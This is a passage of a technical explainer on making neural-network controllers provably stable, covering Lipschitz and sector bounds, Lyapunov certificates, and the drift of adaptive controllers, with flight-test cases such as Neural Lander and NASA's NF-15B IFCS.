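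A monotonic network's output either never falls or never rises as its input rises. An engineer can build the first kind by allowing no negative weights and using activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU or tanh. Each layer then preserves the order of its inputs. If M is a network of this kind, the command u = M(0) − M(x) never pushes the small plant away from zero.

With ReLU units, positive weights also mean that the graph of M can only bend upwards, so the response can get steeper as x rises but can't level off. Tanh units avoid this restriction.

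The controllers −0.5x and −22x both push in the right direction, but neither stabilizes the small plant. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses layers whose minimum and maximum rates of change are guaranteed by construction. The paper uses these layers in an energy function, not in the controller, but bounding the controller's slope in the same way would stabilize the small plant. If the slope of M always lies between 2 and 10, each step multiplies x by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9, so x shrinks toward zero both inside and outside the training data.

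When a controller has several measurements and commands, limits like these are not enough to guarantee stability, because a command that corrects one quantity can disturb another. The direction of a monotonic constraint also has to be right everywhere the controller operates. A monotonic controller would keep increasing a command beyond the angle at which a wing stalls, even though this no longer adds lift, and training on data from stalled flight could not change that behavior.

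### Fixing the equilibrium and the slope

A designer who knows a good linear law for small deviations can force the network to follow it near the target. Start with any smooth network N(x). Its output at zero may be wrong, so subtract N(0). Its slope at zero, N′(0), may also be wrong, so subtract N′(0)x, which leaves a correction whose value and slope are both zero at x = 0. Then add the chosen linear law, −Kx:

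u = −Kx + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x

At x = 0, the command is zero. The slope of the command is −K + N′(x) − N′(0), which equals −K at x = 0 for any weights. With K = 3 on the small plant, small enough deviations therefore shrink by a fifth per step even before training starts. With several measurements, K and N′(0) become matrices, but the cancellation works the same way. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues' drone controllers with guaranteed local stability, described earlier, rely on this principle.

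The network must have a well-defined slope at the target. A ReLU network's slope is undefined at a bend, and if all its biases (the constants added inside each layer) are zero, it may well have a bend at x = 0. If the target is not at a bend, the network is linear around it, so the correction is exactly zero near the target and starts only at the next bend.

The construction guarantees nothing further out, and it can even cause trouble there. Suppose training produces N(x) = −4 tanh(x), whose slope at zero is −4. The controller becomes

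u = −3x − 4 tanh(x) + 4x = x − 4 tanh(x)

The command's slope at zero is −3, as intended. Far from zero, tanh levels off but the subtracted term N′(0)x keeps growing, so the command pushes x away from zero. The plant follows next x = 1.2x − 0.4 tanh(x), and any x above about 1.92 grows without limit. Adding the raw network to −3x would have been stable from every starting state, at least if the actuator had no limit. The designer can avoid the problem by subtracting N′(0) tanh(x) instead, which has the same slope at zero but levels off.

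The fixed slope can also be wrong for the real plant. If small deviations in that plant grow by 35% per step without control, they still grow by 5% per step with K = 3. Retraining on data from the real plant can't correct this, because the architecture cancels every change that training makes to the slope at zero.

### Limiting how steeply the network responds

A Lipschitz bound also limits the network's response away from the target. A network has Lipschitz bound L if moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance.

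Engineers use spectral normalisation to impose such a bound. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can stretch that distance by at most the product of the layers' norms. During training, the algorithm divides each matrix by its norm and multiplies it by a number chosen so that the product of the norms equals the desired bound.

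On the small plant, let the network add a correction r(x) to the −3 law, with r(0) = 0:

u = −3x + r(x), so next x = 0.8x + 0.1r(x)

If r has Lipschitz bound L, its size is at most L times the size of x. The next x is then at most (0.8 + 0.1L) times the size of the current x, so the deviation shrinks at every step if L is below 2. Three ReLU layers with norms of 1.2 each have a bound of 1.2³ = 1.73, which meets this condition. With norms of 1.3, the bound is 2.20 and the proof fails.

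The small-gain theorem gives the same limit. A part's gain is the most it can amplify a signal, and a loop is stable if the product of its two parts' gains is below 1. With the −3 law in place, the small plant turns a steady correction r into a deviation of 0.5r, and it amplifies no other signal more. The network turns the deviation into a correction at most L times as large. The product of the gains is therefore at most 0.5L, so the theorem requires L to be below 2.

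The Lipschitz bound applies only to the correction, while the linear law keeps stabilising the plant. The total slope therefore stays between −5 and −1 even outside the training data, which rules out the runaways in the earlier two-network example unless the actuator reaches its limit. Bounding the whole command would not ensure stability, because the command −0.5x has a small Lipschitz bound but leaves the plant unstable.

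A network can fail this test and still be stable. Each step multiplies a nonzero x by 0.8 + 0.1r(x)/x, so the deviation shrinks at every step exactly when r(x)/x stays between −18 and 2. The Lipschitz test allows only −2 to 2. For example, the correction r(x) = −8x brings x to zero in a single step but fails the test because its Lipschitz bound is 8.

Multiplying the norms can make the test even stricter. For example, a network that feeds x to two identical ReLU units and subtracts one output from the other always outputs zero. But each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2 and the network fails the test.

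The choice of linear law matters too. With −11x instead of −3x, the linear part alone brings x to zero in one step, and any correction with a Lipschitz bound below 10 passes. The bound then covers the whole stable range. But −11x is unstable if the command arrives one sample late, so a designer relying on a proof that ignores delay could choose the worse controller.

### Recovering safe networks with sectors

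Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, applied the small-gain test to a simulated linear model of an aircraft's pitching motion. The aircraft's gain was 30.8, so the network's gain had to be below 1/30.8, or about 0.032. They set the norm of each of the network's three layers to 0.31, which limits its gain to at most 0.030. An unconstrained network trained for the same task had norms of 9.6, 9.4 and 2.4, which give a bound more than 7,000 times as high. The constrained network was stable but could hardly act on the aircraft and performed poorly. The test also doesn't work for a plant that is unstable on its own, such as an upright pendulum, unless another controller stabilises it first.

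A sector condition sets lower and upper limits on the ratio of the network's output to its input, so it includes the sign of that ratio, which a Lipschitz bound ignores. For example, r(x) = −8 tanh(x) has a Lipschitz bound of 8 and fails the Lipschitz test for the small plant. But r(x)/x always lies between −8 and 0, inside the range from −18 to 2, so the loop is stable.

Sectors become narrower when the inputs are small. The ratio tanh(v)/v lies between 0 and 1 in general, but between 0.92 and 1 if v stays within 0.5 of zero. Suppose a network alone controls the small plant with u = −4 tanh(x). Over all x, the ratio u/x runs from −4 to 0, and ratios above −1 don't stabilise the plant. If x stays between −3 and 3, the ratio stays below −1.3, and the proof succeeds. The proof can only be local, because x grows without bound if it starts above about 4.

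For larger networks, engineers treat every hidden unit as a gain that can take any value in its sector. They look for a quadratic energy function of the state that decreases over time whatever values the gains take. The conditions on this function are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve. A solution gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop provably converges.

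Takase and colleagues normalised only the hidden layers, left the output layer free and used matrix inequalities to test stability after training. Normalisation kept the inputs to the hidden units small over a larger set of states, so the sectors bounding their activation functions stayed narrow. In the aircraft task, the output layer's norm rose to 24. The small-gain condition requires a product below 1, and here it was over 700, but the matrix inequalities still certified local stability. Performance was close to that of the unconstrained network, and the certified region was larger.

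On the pendulum, norms of 0.5 gave a larger certified region than norms of 1.0 or 1.5, but the network learned more slowly. Both plants were linear models. The pendulum model was linearised around the upright position, but some runs started half a turn away, where it no longer describes a pendulum. Neither the runs nor the certificates therefore show how a real pendulum would behave.

### Neural Lander

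*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) used spectral normalisation on a real drone. Close to the ground, air from the rotors pushes a drone upwards in ways that simple models describe badly, which makes precise landing difficult. The network predicts the forces missing from the usual model, and a conventional tracking controller subtracts this prediction from the force it commands.

The drone weighed 1.47 kilograms, and 17 cameras in the room measured its position. An expert pilot flew it by hand for 350 seconds to produce the training data, first at heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres and then with random movements. The ReLU network had four hidden layers and took height, velocity, orientation and the rotor commands as inputs.

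The controller uses the predicted force to choose rotor commands, but that force also depends on the commands. The controller therefore predicts the force from the previous command and repeats the calculation. Each repetition shrinks the remaining error if the network's Lipschitz bound is low enough, so normalisation helps the calculation converge as well as making the network smoother.

| Task and measure | Tracking controller alone | With the learned force model |
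|---|---|---|
| Landing, height error | 0.13 m | 0 |
| Flight close to a table, height error | 0.153 m | 0.027 m |

Sideways drift during landing also fell by up to 90%. A linear force model reduced the height error but couldn't complete the landing, which suggests the task needed a nonlinear model.

These figures compare flying with and without a learned model. There is less evidence for normalisation itself. Shi and colleagues report that the unnormalised network could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash, but they don't say how often. They also found that the normalised network's predictions were much smoother than the unnormalised network's for descents at 1 to 2 metres per second, which the training data didn't include.

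Their stability proof makes three assumptions:

- The desired position, velocity and acceleration stay within limits.
- From one step to the next, the command changes by at most a small number ρ times the tracking error, a combination of the errors in velocity and position.
- The error of the force prediction never exceeds some number ε in the region where the drone flies.

Under these assumptions, the position error ends up no larger than

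ε / (a(k − Lρ))

where k is the smallest feedback gain on the tracking error, a is the rate at which position errors fade and L is the network's Lipschitz bound. The formula resembles the small plant's limit of 0.5E, with an extra term for the commands that lag one step behind. It requires k to be larger than Lρ, so a steeper network needs stronger feedback.

The second assumption can't hold exactly on a curved path, because it would rule out any change of command whenever the tracking error is zero. Shi and colleagues justify it as an approximation, arguing that the motors and the orientation control react much faster than the position control. The third assumption is harder to defend, because spectral normalisation limits how quickly the prediction changes but doesn't limit its error, and the team measured that error only where the drone flew.

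In the sequel, *Neural-Swarm*, Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the forces that small drones exert on each other when they fly close together. The controller also accumulates past errors, which removes the effect of any constant prediction error, so the proof now needs a limit only on how fast the prediction error changes. In flights with two to five drones, the worst height errors were up to four times smaller than without the prediction.

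### Training with a Lyapunov function

For a loop that runs in steps, a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity mentioned earlier, has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the equilibrium.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V is lower at the next state than at the present one, except at the equilibrium.

For the small plant, V = x² works. Each step multiplies V by 0.64 under the control law −3x, so V falls, and by 1.1025 under −0.5x, so V rises. With this method, an engineer has to check only one step from each state, instead of following every possible motion forever.

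Engineers often train a second network to act as V for larger plants. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that training both networks together from random weights often fails. They first train the controller to copy an LQR, the kind of linear law that Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues used, then train V for this controller, and finally train both together.

During the last two stages, a search looks for counterexamples, which are states where V rises or stays the same. It starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that makes V rise most. It then adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data. After training, a verifier checks the conditions over the whole region, not just at sampled states. If the check fails, its counterexamples go into the next round of training.

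The network's architecture can reduce this work. An ordinary network may violate the second condition, so training has to penalise low values of V and the verifier has to check that the condition holds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare ordinary networks with ones whose structure guarantees that V is positive away from the equilibrium. One kind computes V as the squared distance between the network's outputs at x and at the equilibrium, and its layers guarantee that different states give different outputs. With these networks, only the third condition needs training and proof.

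Even after a successful check, some states in the region may be unsafe, because with two or more state variables, V can fall at every step while the state leaves the region. To exclude these states, Ledesma Martin and Pauli find the lowest value of V in the band of states just outside the region that the loop could reach in one step from inside it. A loop that starts inside the region with V below that value can never reach the band, because V keeps falling. These starting states form the certified part of the region of attraction, which is the set of states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium.

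The proof usually leaves out a small region around the equilibrium, where V falls too little for the computer to confirm. Under the −3 law, x² falls by less than a millionth once x is within 0.001 of zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one such verifier, includes an example that tolerates an increase of up to a millionth. With V = x² on the small plant, this tolerance would let the unstable law −0.5x pass anywhere within 0.003 of zero. Fixing the slope at the equilibrium can cover the omitted region if the engineer shows that its effect extends to the region's edge.

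### How large a plant can engineers certify?

In 2025, Li and colleagues aimed to certify larger regions. They expanded the training region as simulated motions travelled further, and chose training states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. They then refined the result with a counterexample search. The table compares each region's volume with the largest from three earlier methods.

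| Plant | State variables | Volume compared with the best earlier method | Evidence | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple plants, such as a pendulum, in six versions | 2 | 2.3 to 6 times | Formal proof | 3 to 4 seconds each |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 330 times | Formal proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | About 150,000 times | A search found no counterexample; the proof covers only the invariance of a smaller set | 58 hours for the invariance proof |
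| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No earlier result | More than a million simulated runs converged | No proof |

The largest ratio is therefore for a region that nobody has proved. A quadrotor that starts in an invariant set stays there, but it may not settle at its target. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) had already verified a region for a six-variable quadrotor, including a version whose position was measured only through six distances. An engineer who needs a certificate may prefer a proved region even if it is much smaller.

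In the twelve-variable case, longer searches often still found states where V failed to fall, even though all the simulated runs converged. Similarly, in the cart-pole experiments, when Li and colleagues left out the refinement stage, the networks passed the simulation test every time but never passed the counterexample search or the formal proof. The proof may have failed because of V rather than the controller, so these networks may have been stable, but the simulated runs couldn't establish that.

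The 2026 results are for smaller plants. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for an iron ball floating in a magnetic field, a plant with three state variables. The controller's architecture fixes the equilibrium and keeps the commands within their limits. The calculated region where V decreases was larger than the certified region, so the certificate was conservative. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a faster exact check of the Lyapunov conditions, but only for shallow ReLU networks.

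A certificate also depends on the plant model and on the software that checks it. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* reports that the program used for an earlier published verification skipped parts of the region. Some proofs use a neural network as the plant model. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) did this in an early method for training the controller and V together, and a quadrotor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) does the same. This makes the calculation easier, but the proof then applies to the network rather than to the plant it imitates.

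A proof can therefore be correct for the model even though the real loop is unstable. In the earlier example, where the designer assumes a growth factor of 1.0, V = x² falls everywhere on the model under −0.5x, but the real x keeps growing. An engineer can guard against this by requiring V to fall for every plausible growth factor. Under the −3 law, V falls for any factor of at least 1.0 and below 1.3.

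### Choosing a method

A controller can combine several of these methods, such as a fixed equilibrium, a limited output and a Lyapunov certificate. For each method, the last column of the table gives an error in the small plant's model that would make it fail.

| Method | Knowledge needed | Guarantee | Cost | If the plant model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | A way to score violations | None | Tuning the penalty's weight | With an actuator half as strong, slopes have to be below −2; a penalty that stops at −1 allows −1.5, and x grows |
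| Penalty over cells | A plant model and safe example data | A limit on the violation in the next step, for the cells covered | Thousands of calculations in each round | With 20% growth, the next x can lie outside the calculated box |
| Output layer | Actuator limits; for limits on the state, also a plant model | Commands or states stay within limits | Harder training near the limits | Command limits still hold; with 20% growth, x can reach 1.1 |
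| Monotonic network | The direction of the actuator's effect | The command never pushes the wrong way | Fewer possible responses | With reversed wiring, the command never pushes the right way |
| Fixed equilibrium and slope | The equilibrium command and a good linear law | Stability near the target | Calculating the network's slope at the target | With 35% growth, small deviations grow and retraining can't help |
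| Lipschitz bound on the correction | A stabilising linear law and the plant's gain | Stability from every state, if the actuator is strong enough | Excludes many safe networks | With 15% growth, a bound of 1.73 no longer ensures stability |
| Sectors and matrix inequalities | A linear model, or limits on how far the plant departs from one | Stability from a calculated set of states | A test after training, which may fail | With 30% growth, the region for −4 tanh(x) shrinks from about 4 to about 1 |
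| Lyapunov training | A model of the plant throughout the region | Convergence from the certified region, usually to a small neighbourhood of the target | Repeated training and up to days of verification | With 30% growth, V = x² stops falling under the −3 law |

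## Networks that keep learning in operation

Engineers choose constraints for the plant they know, but plants change in service: actuators wear out, loads vary and aircraft suffer damage. In 1984 the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber when its wing sweep changed without the matching transfer of fuel, leaving it too unstable for its control system. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth cites the accident as an example of a sudden change that a controller might handle if it could learn in flight.

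Learning in operation adds a second feedback loop. The error changes the weights, the weights change the commands, and the commands change the next error. This loop can also become unstable, often after performance has improved for a long time.

### How weights drift

Suppose the small plant's controller commands u = −kx and learns the gain k by the rule

next k = k + 0.1x²

A deviation may mean that k is too low, so the rule raises k. This works well without disturbances. Starting from x = 1 and k = 3, the deviation dies out before k has risen by 0.3.

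Suppose a steady push adds 0.1 to x at every step. Then x settles near 1/(k − 1), which is 0.5 when k = 3, instead of going to zero. The rule raises k, which shrinks the offset but never removes it, so k keeps rising. Suppose also that commands arrive one step late and the designer has overlooked the delay.

| Gain k | Steps so far | Offset in x | Factor per step for other deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
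| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | About 180 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 8 | About 1,100 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 10 | About 2,400 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

An engineer who watches only the offset sees the controller improve for 2,400 steps. Once k passes 10, x starts to oscillate with growing swings. These larger deviations raise k faster, and the rule cannot lower it.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) compares this drift to windup, in which a controller that sums its errors over time keeps adding an error it can't remove. Random sensor noise keeps raising k, just as a steady push does, because the squares of positive and negative readings don't cancel even when the readings themselves do.

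Weights can also drift because the data contain too little information, a condition that control engineers call poor excitation. Suppose a learning controller estimates the small plant's two coefficients while it commands u = −3x. The data show only that x shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step. The true coefficients, 1.1 and 0.1, fit this, but so do 0.89 and 0.03, and noise can move the estimates from one pair to the other. A controller that uses the second pair to bring x to zero in one step would command about −29.7x, which on the real plant multiplies x by −1.87.

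Anderson describes a general problem with adaptive control in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*. A model identified under one controller is valid only for a limited range of other controllers, so a controller change based on that model may destabilise the plant. He also describes bursting, in which the estimates drift during a quiet period, when the signals carry too little information to correct them, until the loop oscillates. The oscillation provides enough information for the estimates to recover, and then the drift begins again.

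### Rohrs's counterexample

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that the standard adaptive controllers of the time could fail in this way on a harmless-looking plant. Their controller assumed that the output y responded to the command u according to

rate of change of y = −y + 2u

In this model, negative feedback is stable at any gain, so a learning rule can raise the gain without limit. The plant in the counterexample also had a faster part that the model left out, whose own motions die out about 15 times as quickly as those of the modelled part. This part adds a small lag, which makes the loop unstable when the feedback gain exceeds 17.

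With a constant target, a small sinusoidal disturbance in the measurement is enough to take the gain there. The learning rule multiplies the tracking error by the measured output. Because the disturbance appears in both, their product has a positive average even when the loop is behaving well, so the gain climbs. A target signal that oscillates at about 16 radians per second also causes instability. At that frequency, the plant's output lags the command by half a cycle, so the rule pushes the gains in the wrong direction.

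Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers couldn't use the existing algorithms with confidence. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) studied a slow form of the instability, in which small neglected time constants make the learned parameters drift. They noted that this form does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that limiting the learned parameters keeps every signal bounded for a class of neglected dynamics, and demonstrates this on the plant from Rohrs's counterexample. However, an engineer has to know something about the neglected dynamics to calculate the limits.

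### Restraining the weights

A dead zone stops learning while the error is small. If the small plant's rule ignores deviations below 0.2, the steady push of 0.1 raises k only to 6. A push of 0.2 would raise k to 11 before learning stopped, and with the delay the loop is unstable when k is above 10, so the engineer has to know how large the disturbances can be. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) recommends dead zones and known parameter limits against both disturbances and sensor noise.

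Leakage pulls the weights back towards zero or some other chosen value. If k loses 0.1% of its value at each step, the push of 0.1 takes it to about 5.3, where learning and leakage balance. But leakage also erases useful learning. With no push, k falls from 3 to below 1 in about 1,100 steps, after which the plant is unstable until a deviation grows large enough to raise k again. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) cites simplicity as an advantage of leakage, but notes that the remaining error depends on the unknown parameter.

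Normalisation slows learning when signals are large. For example, dividing the small plant's learning step by 1 + x² keeps any single change in k below 0.1. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) uses normalisation and dead zones to make adaptive controllers more robust. On the small plant, normalisation alone would not stop the drift, because the offset that causes it is small.

Projection keeps the weights inside a fixed set. If k is limited to 8, the drift stops at 8, with x at 0.14. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in its experiments, but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the limit.

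### NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tested learning networks in flight on a heavily modified F-15. The main flights began in early 2006. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's motion with a model of the desired response and corrected the difference. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added further corrections. Each network computed a weighted sum of its inputs, and the three had 23 weights in all.

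Every 0.0125 seconds, each weight W changed at a rate of

−G(error × input + L × size of error × W)

where G sets the speed of learning and L the strength of the leakage. The leakage stops when the error is zero, so quiet flight doesn't erase what the network has learned. The engineers also limited the size of the weights and added dead zones, which they set at 120% of the errors that a healthy aircraft showed in simulated manoeuvres. The design therefore included leakage, projection and dead zones.

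In one group of tests, the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small surfaces in front of the wings, responded to the angle of attack. A more negative canard setting simulated a more severe failure. Bosworth reports how much the loop gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable, and how much extra phase lag the loop could tolerate, which is called the phase margin.

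| Canard setting | Tolerated fall in gain, no learning | Tolerated fall in gain, learning | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown | 12° | Not yet flown |

Learning helped here, but the weights didn't settle, especially after the larger failures. When a pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. As on the small plant, tracking improved but the loop moved closer to oscillating. The loop gain kept rising, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule reduced the tracking error without measuring the stability margin.

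According to Bosworth's summary of the programme, turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning in flight. The safety system disconnected the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

### When the pilot adapts too

In the other main test, the left stabilator froze. The stabilators are the horizontal tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one stuck, a pitch command produced half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

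*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) found no consistent improvement from learning. Pitch control generally got better, and in one case the unwanted roll fell by about 30%. But in two of his three tests with learning on, one pilot rated precise sideways control at 7, worse than the 4 and 3 he had given precise flying with the same failures and learning off. In those two tests, he experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections amplify a swing instead of damping it.

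Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced one of these oscillations to a weight on the roll command in the pitch network. The weight reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the response to the pilot's roll commands. In a linear model of the aircraft, moving a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored a normal response. The network never made this change in flight because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, where learning stops to prevent drift.

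The pilots were also learning. One pilot's rating for precise flying improved from 5 on his first flight with the failure to 3 on a later one, both without the network. During the formation task, he unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to counter the unwanted roll. This linked the pitch and roll signals that the network learned from, which may have affected its weights. An engineer who tests a learning controller with a simulated pilot that never adapts would miss this interaction.

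*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, identifies a deeper fault in the design. One of the network's inputs was the conventional controller's correction, which came from the same error that drove the learning. The two signals usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of four to five time steps between the network and the flight computer also caused errors that no weight could remove. These errors raised the weight, and the higher gain caused oscillations that raised it faster, even after the pilot had stopped giving commands. The small plant's gain grows uncontrollably in the same way.

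The redesigned network no longer received that input. It had one dead zone per axis instead of one per weight, learned more slowly during aggressive manoeuvres, and shrank every weight slightly at each update. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without a network, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one. In banking manoeuvres, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. With two pilots, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The roll-rate figure is better evidence, although the pilots couldn't repeat their inputs exactly.

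A Lyapunov proof for the control scheme guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. An oscillation of limited size is also bounded, so the proof does not rule out oscillations that a pilot finds hard to control.

### Protecting the aircraft from the network

The network ran on a single research processor with no backup, so the engineers had to assume that it might suddenly send an extreme command and hold it. The flight computer therefore disconnected the network if quantities such as acceleration, roll rate or angle of attack left their permitted ranges. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the disconnection came too late in simulation. After an extreme pitch command, the flight computer disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum took it to about 10.5 g.

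The team added a floating limiter, which allows the network's command to change quickly only inside a window that slowly follows the command. A command that persists in one direction soon reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command stays there, the limiter disconnects the network. With the limiter, acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g in the same simulated failure.

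The redesigned network's weights still drifted. In a simulator test with no failure, four yaw weights grew throughout each run. They stayed small and caused only minor jolts when the network was disconnected, but a longer flight would have given them more time to grow.

### Forgetting, and learning in deep networks

A network can also lose a safe response it already had. Suppose the small plant sometimes carries a lighter load, under which each unit of command moves x by 0.3 instead of 0.1. A gain of k = 3 suits both loads, since each step multiplies x by 0.2 under the light load and 0.8 under the heavy one. After a long period with only the heavy load, learning raises k to 8, which improves the heavy-load factor to 0.3. When the light load returns, each step multiplies x by −1.3, so x alternates in sign and grows in size.

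Deep networks are especially prone to losing what they learned earlier when they are updated, because one weight affects the output for many inputs. Elkins and Fahimi (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems*, point out that retraining a whole network on recent data can overwrite earlier learning, while retraining it on all the data takes more computation as the data accumulates. They keep the earlier layers fixed and adjust only the last one during operation.

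In a simulation by Elkins and Fahimi, a network learned to predict the motion of a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, then had to predict a version with one coefficient 50% higher. The fixed network predicted the new motion poorly, while the adapting network followed it. Elkins and Fahimi prove that the prediction error reaches zero in finite time if the target changes smoothly enough and the network's inputs change at a known rate. If noise affects that rate, they prove only that the error stays within a limit, which spectral normalisation during training helps to control.

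The guarantee covers only the current prediction. A last layer that changes continuously can give the right output now and still be wrong for states the plant was in a minute ago, so the proof does not rule out forgetting. The experiment tested prediction rather than control, so the network's errors had no effect on the oscillator.

Evidence from newer work is still limited, as the Fermilab beam controller described earlier has run only in simulation. Retraining it against a model avoids sending trial commands to the beam, but the controller would still learn the wrong behavior from a model that fits the data for the wrong reasons, like the one with coefficients 0.89 and 0.03. Freezing the weights doesn't remove the danger either, since the network in Lippi's diverging joint simulations was frozen.

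### Limiting what a network may learn

On the small plant, suppose projection keeps k between 2 and 8 during learning. The factor 1.1 − 0.1k then stays between 0.3 and 0.9, so every deviation shrinks by at least a tenth per step. This guarantee holds even if the learning rule is badly wrong or changes k at every step.

The argument works because the state is a single number. With two or more, a controller can destabilise the plant by switching among gains that are each stable when held fixed. A one-step delay is enough to show this, because the state then includes the previous x as well as the present one. With the delay, gains of 1.1 and 9.8 are each stable when held fixed, but if the controller repeatedly uses 1.1 for one step and 9.8 for the next three, deviations grow by about 6% every four steps. With gains of 2 and 8, the same pattern shrinks deviations by about a quarter, though that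 doesn't prove that other patterns are safe. Engineers need a proof that covers all the permitted changes, such as a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every permitted gain.

Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, apply limits of this kind to a network made of readable rules, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). Its rules are fuzzy, so each can apply partly. On the small plant, one rule might command −3x when x is small and another −5x when x is large. If x = 0.6 counts as 40% small and 60% large, the network commands −4.2x.

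Engineers write what they know about the plant as rules and insert them into the network before training. They then analyse how learning could change each rule, which changes would create a hazard, and what limits would exclude those changes. The network learns only within these limits, and engineers can read the changed rules and analyse them again. If the limits keep both slopes on the small plant between 2 and 8, any weighted average of them is also in that range, so the earlier guarantee covers the whole network.

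Kurd and Kelly say the design allows "certified learning", meaning that it supports the arguments a developer would need for certification. The limits restrict the network to behaviour that the hazard analysis found safe, so they can be no better than that analysis.

### When the limits stop protecting

The main application was a gas-turbine aircraft engine, where such networks could control the fuel flow, the exhaust nozzle and the vanes that direct air into the compressor. One major hazard is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. In 2009, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues returned to this engine in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* and described several weaknesses of their earlier approach.

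Fixed limits can become invalid when conditions change. In normal flight, the example engine should keep a surge margin of 6.6% in both compressors and a turbine blade temperature of no more than 813 °C. To avoid a collision, the pilot may need all the available thrust, so a surge margin of 1% and a blade temperature of 1,730 °C become acceptable. A network confined to the normal limits would protect the engine, but the aircraft might be lost because it lacked the thrust to avoid the collision.

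The small plant's limits can fail too. If the actuator loses 60% of its effect, each unit of command moves x by only 0.04. The lowest permitted gain, 2, then multiplies x by 1.02, so the lower limit no longer guarantees stability, although the network could still stabilize the plant by learning a gain k above 2.5. If the actuator loses 90%, even the highest permitted gain, 8, multiplies x by 1.02. Every permitted gain is then unstable, and the limits prevent the network from learning one that would work.

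Kurd and colleagues also concede that deriving such limits is impractical for controllers with several inputs. Engineers cannot analyse each learning controller in an engine separately either, because a change in fuel flow affects how the vanes and nozzle must be set.

The 2009 paper proposes recalculating the limits during operation. A detailed model of the engine would predict the risks of each new set of rules, and the system would adopt only sets whose predicted risks were acceptable. The paper illustrates this check with a computer model of a Rolls-Royce engine, but it presents the scheme as a framework that still needs much work and doesn't show a network learning safely on a real engine. The model would also have to stay accurate after damage or a failure, when engineers know least about the engine.

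Changing the limits can be hazardous because it may cause a spike in the command. On the small plant with 90% of its actuator's effect gone, gains between 20 and 80 would restore the original factors of 0.3 to 0.9. But if x is 0.5 when the new limits take effect, the command jumps from −4 to −10 or lower in one step, at least three times the change that a rate limit of 2 per step allows. Kurd and colleagues suggest smoothing the transition, which has to finish before the plant leaves its safe range. With the old gain of 8 still in place, x grows from 0.5 by 2% per step and passes 1 after 36 steps.

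## Checking and correcting commands at run time

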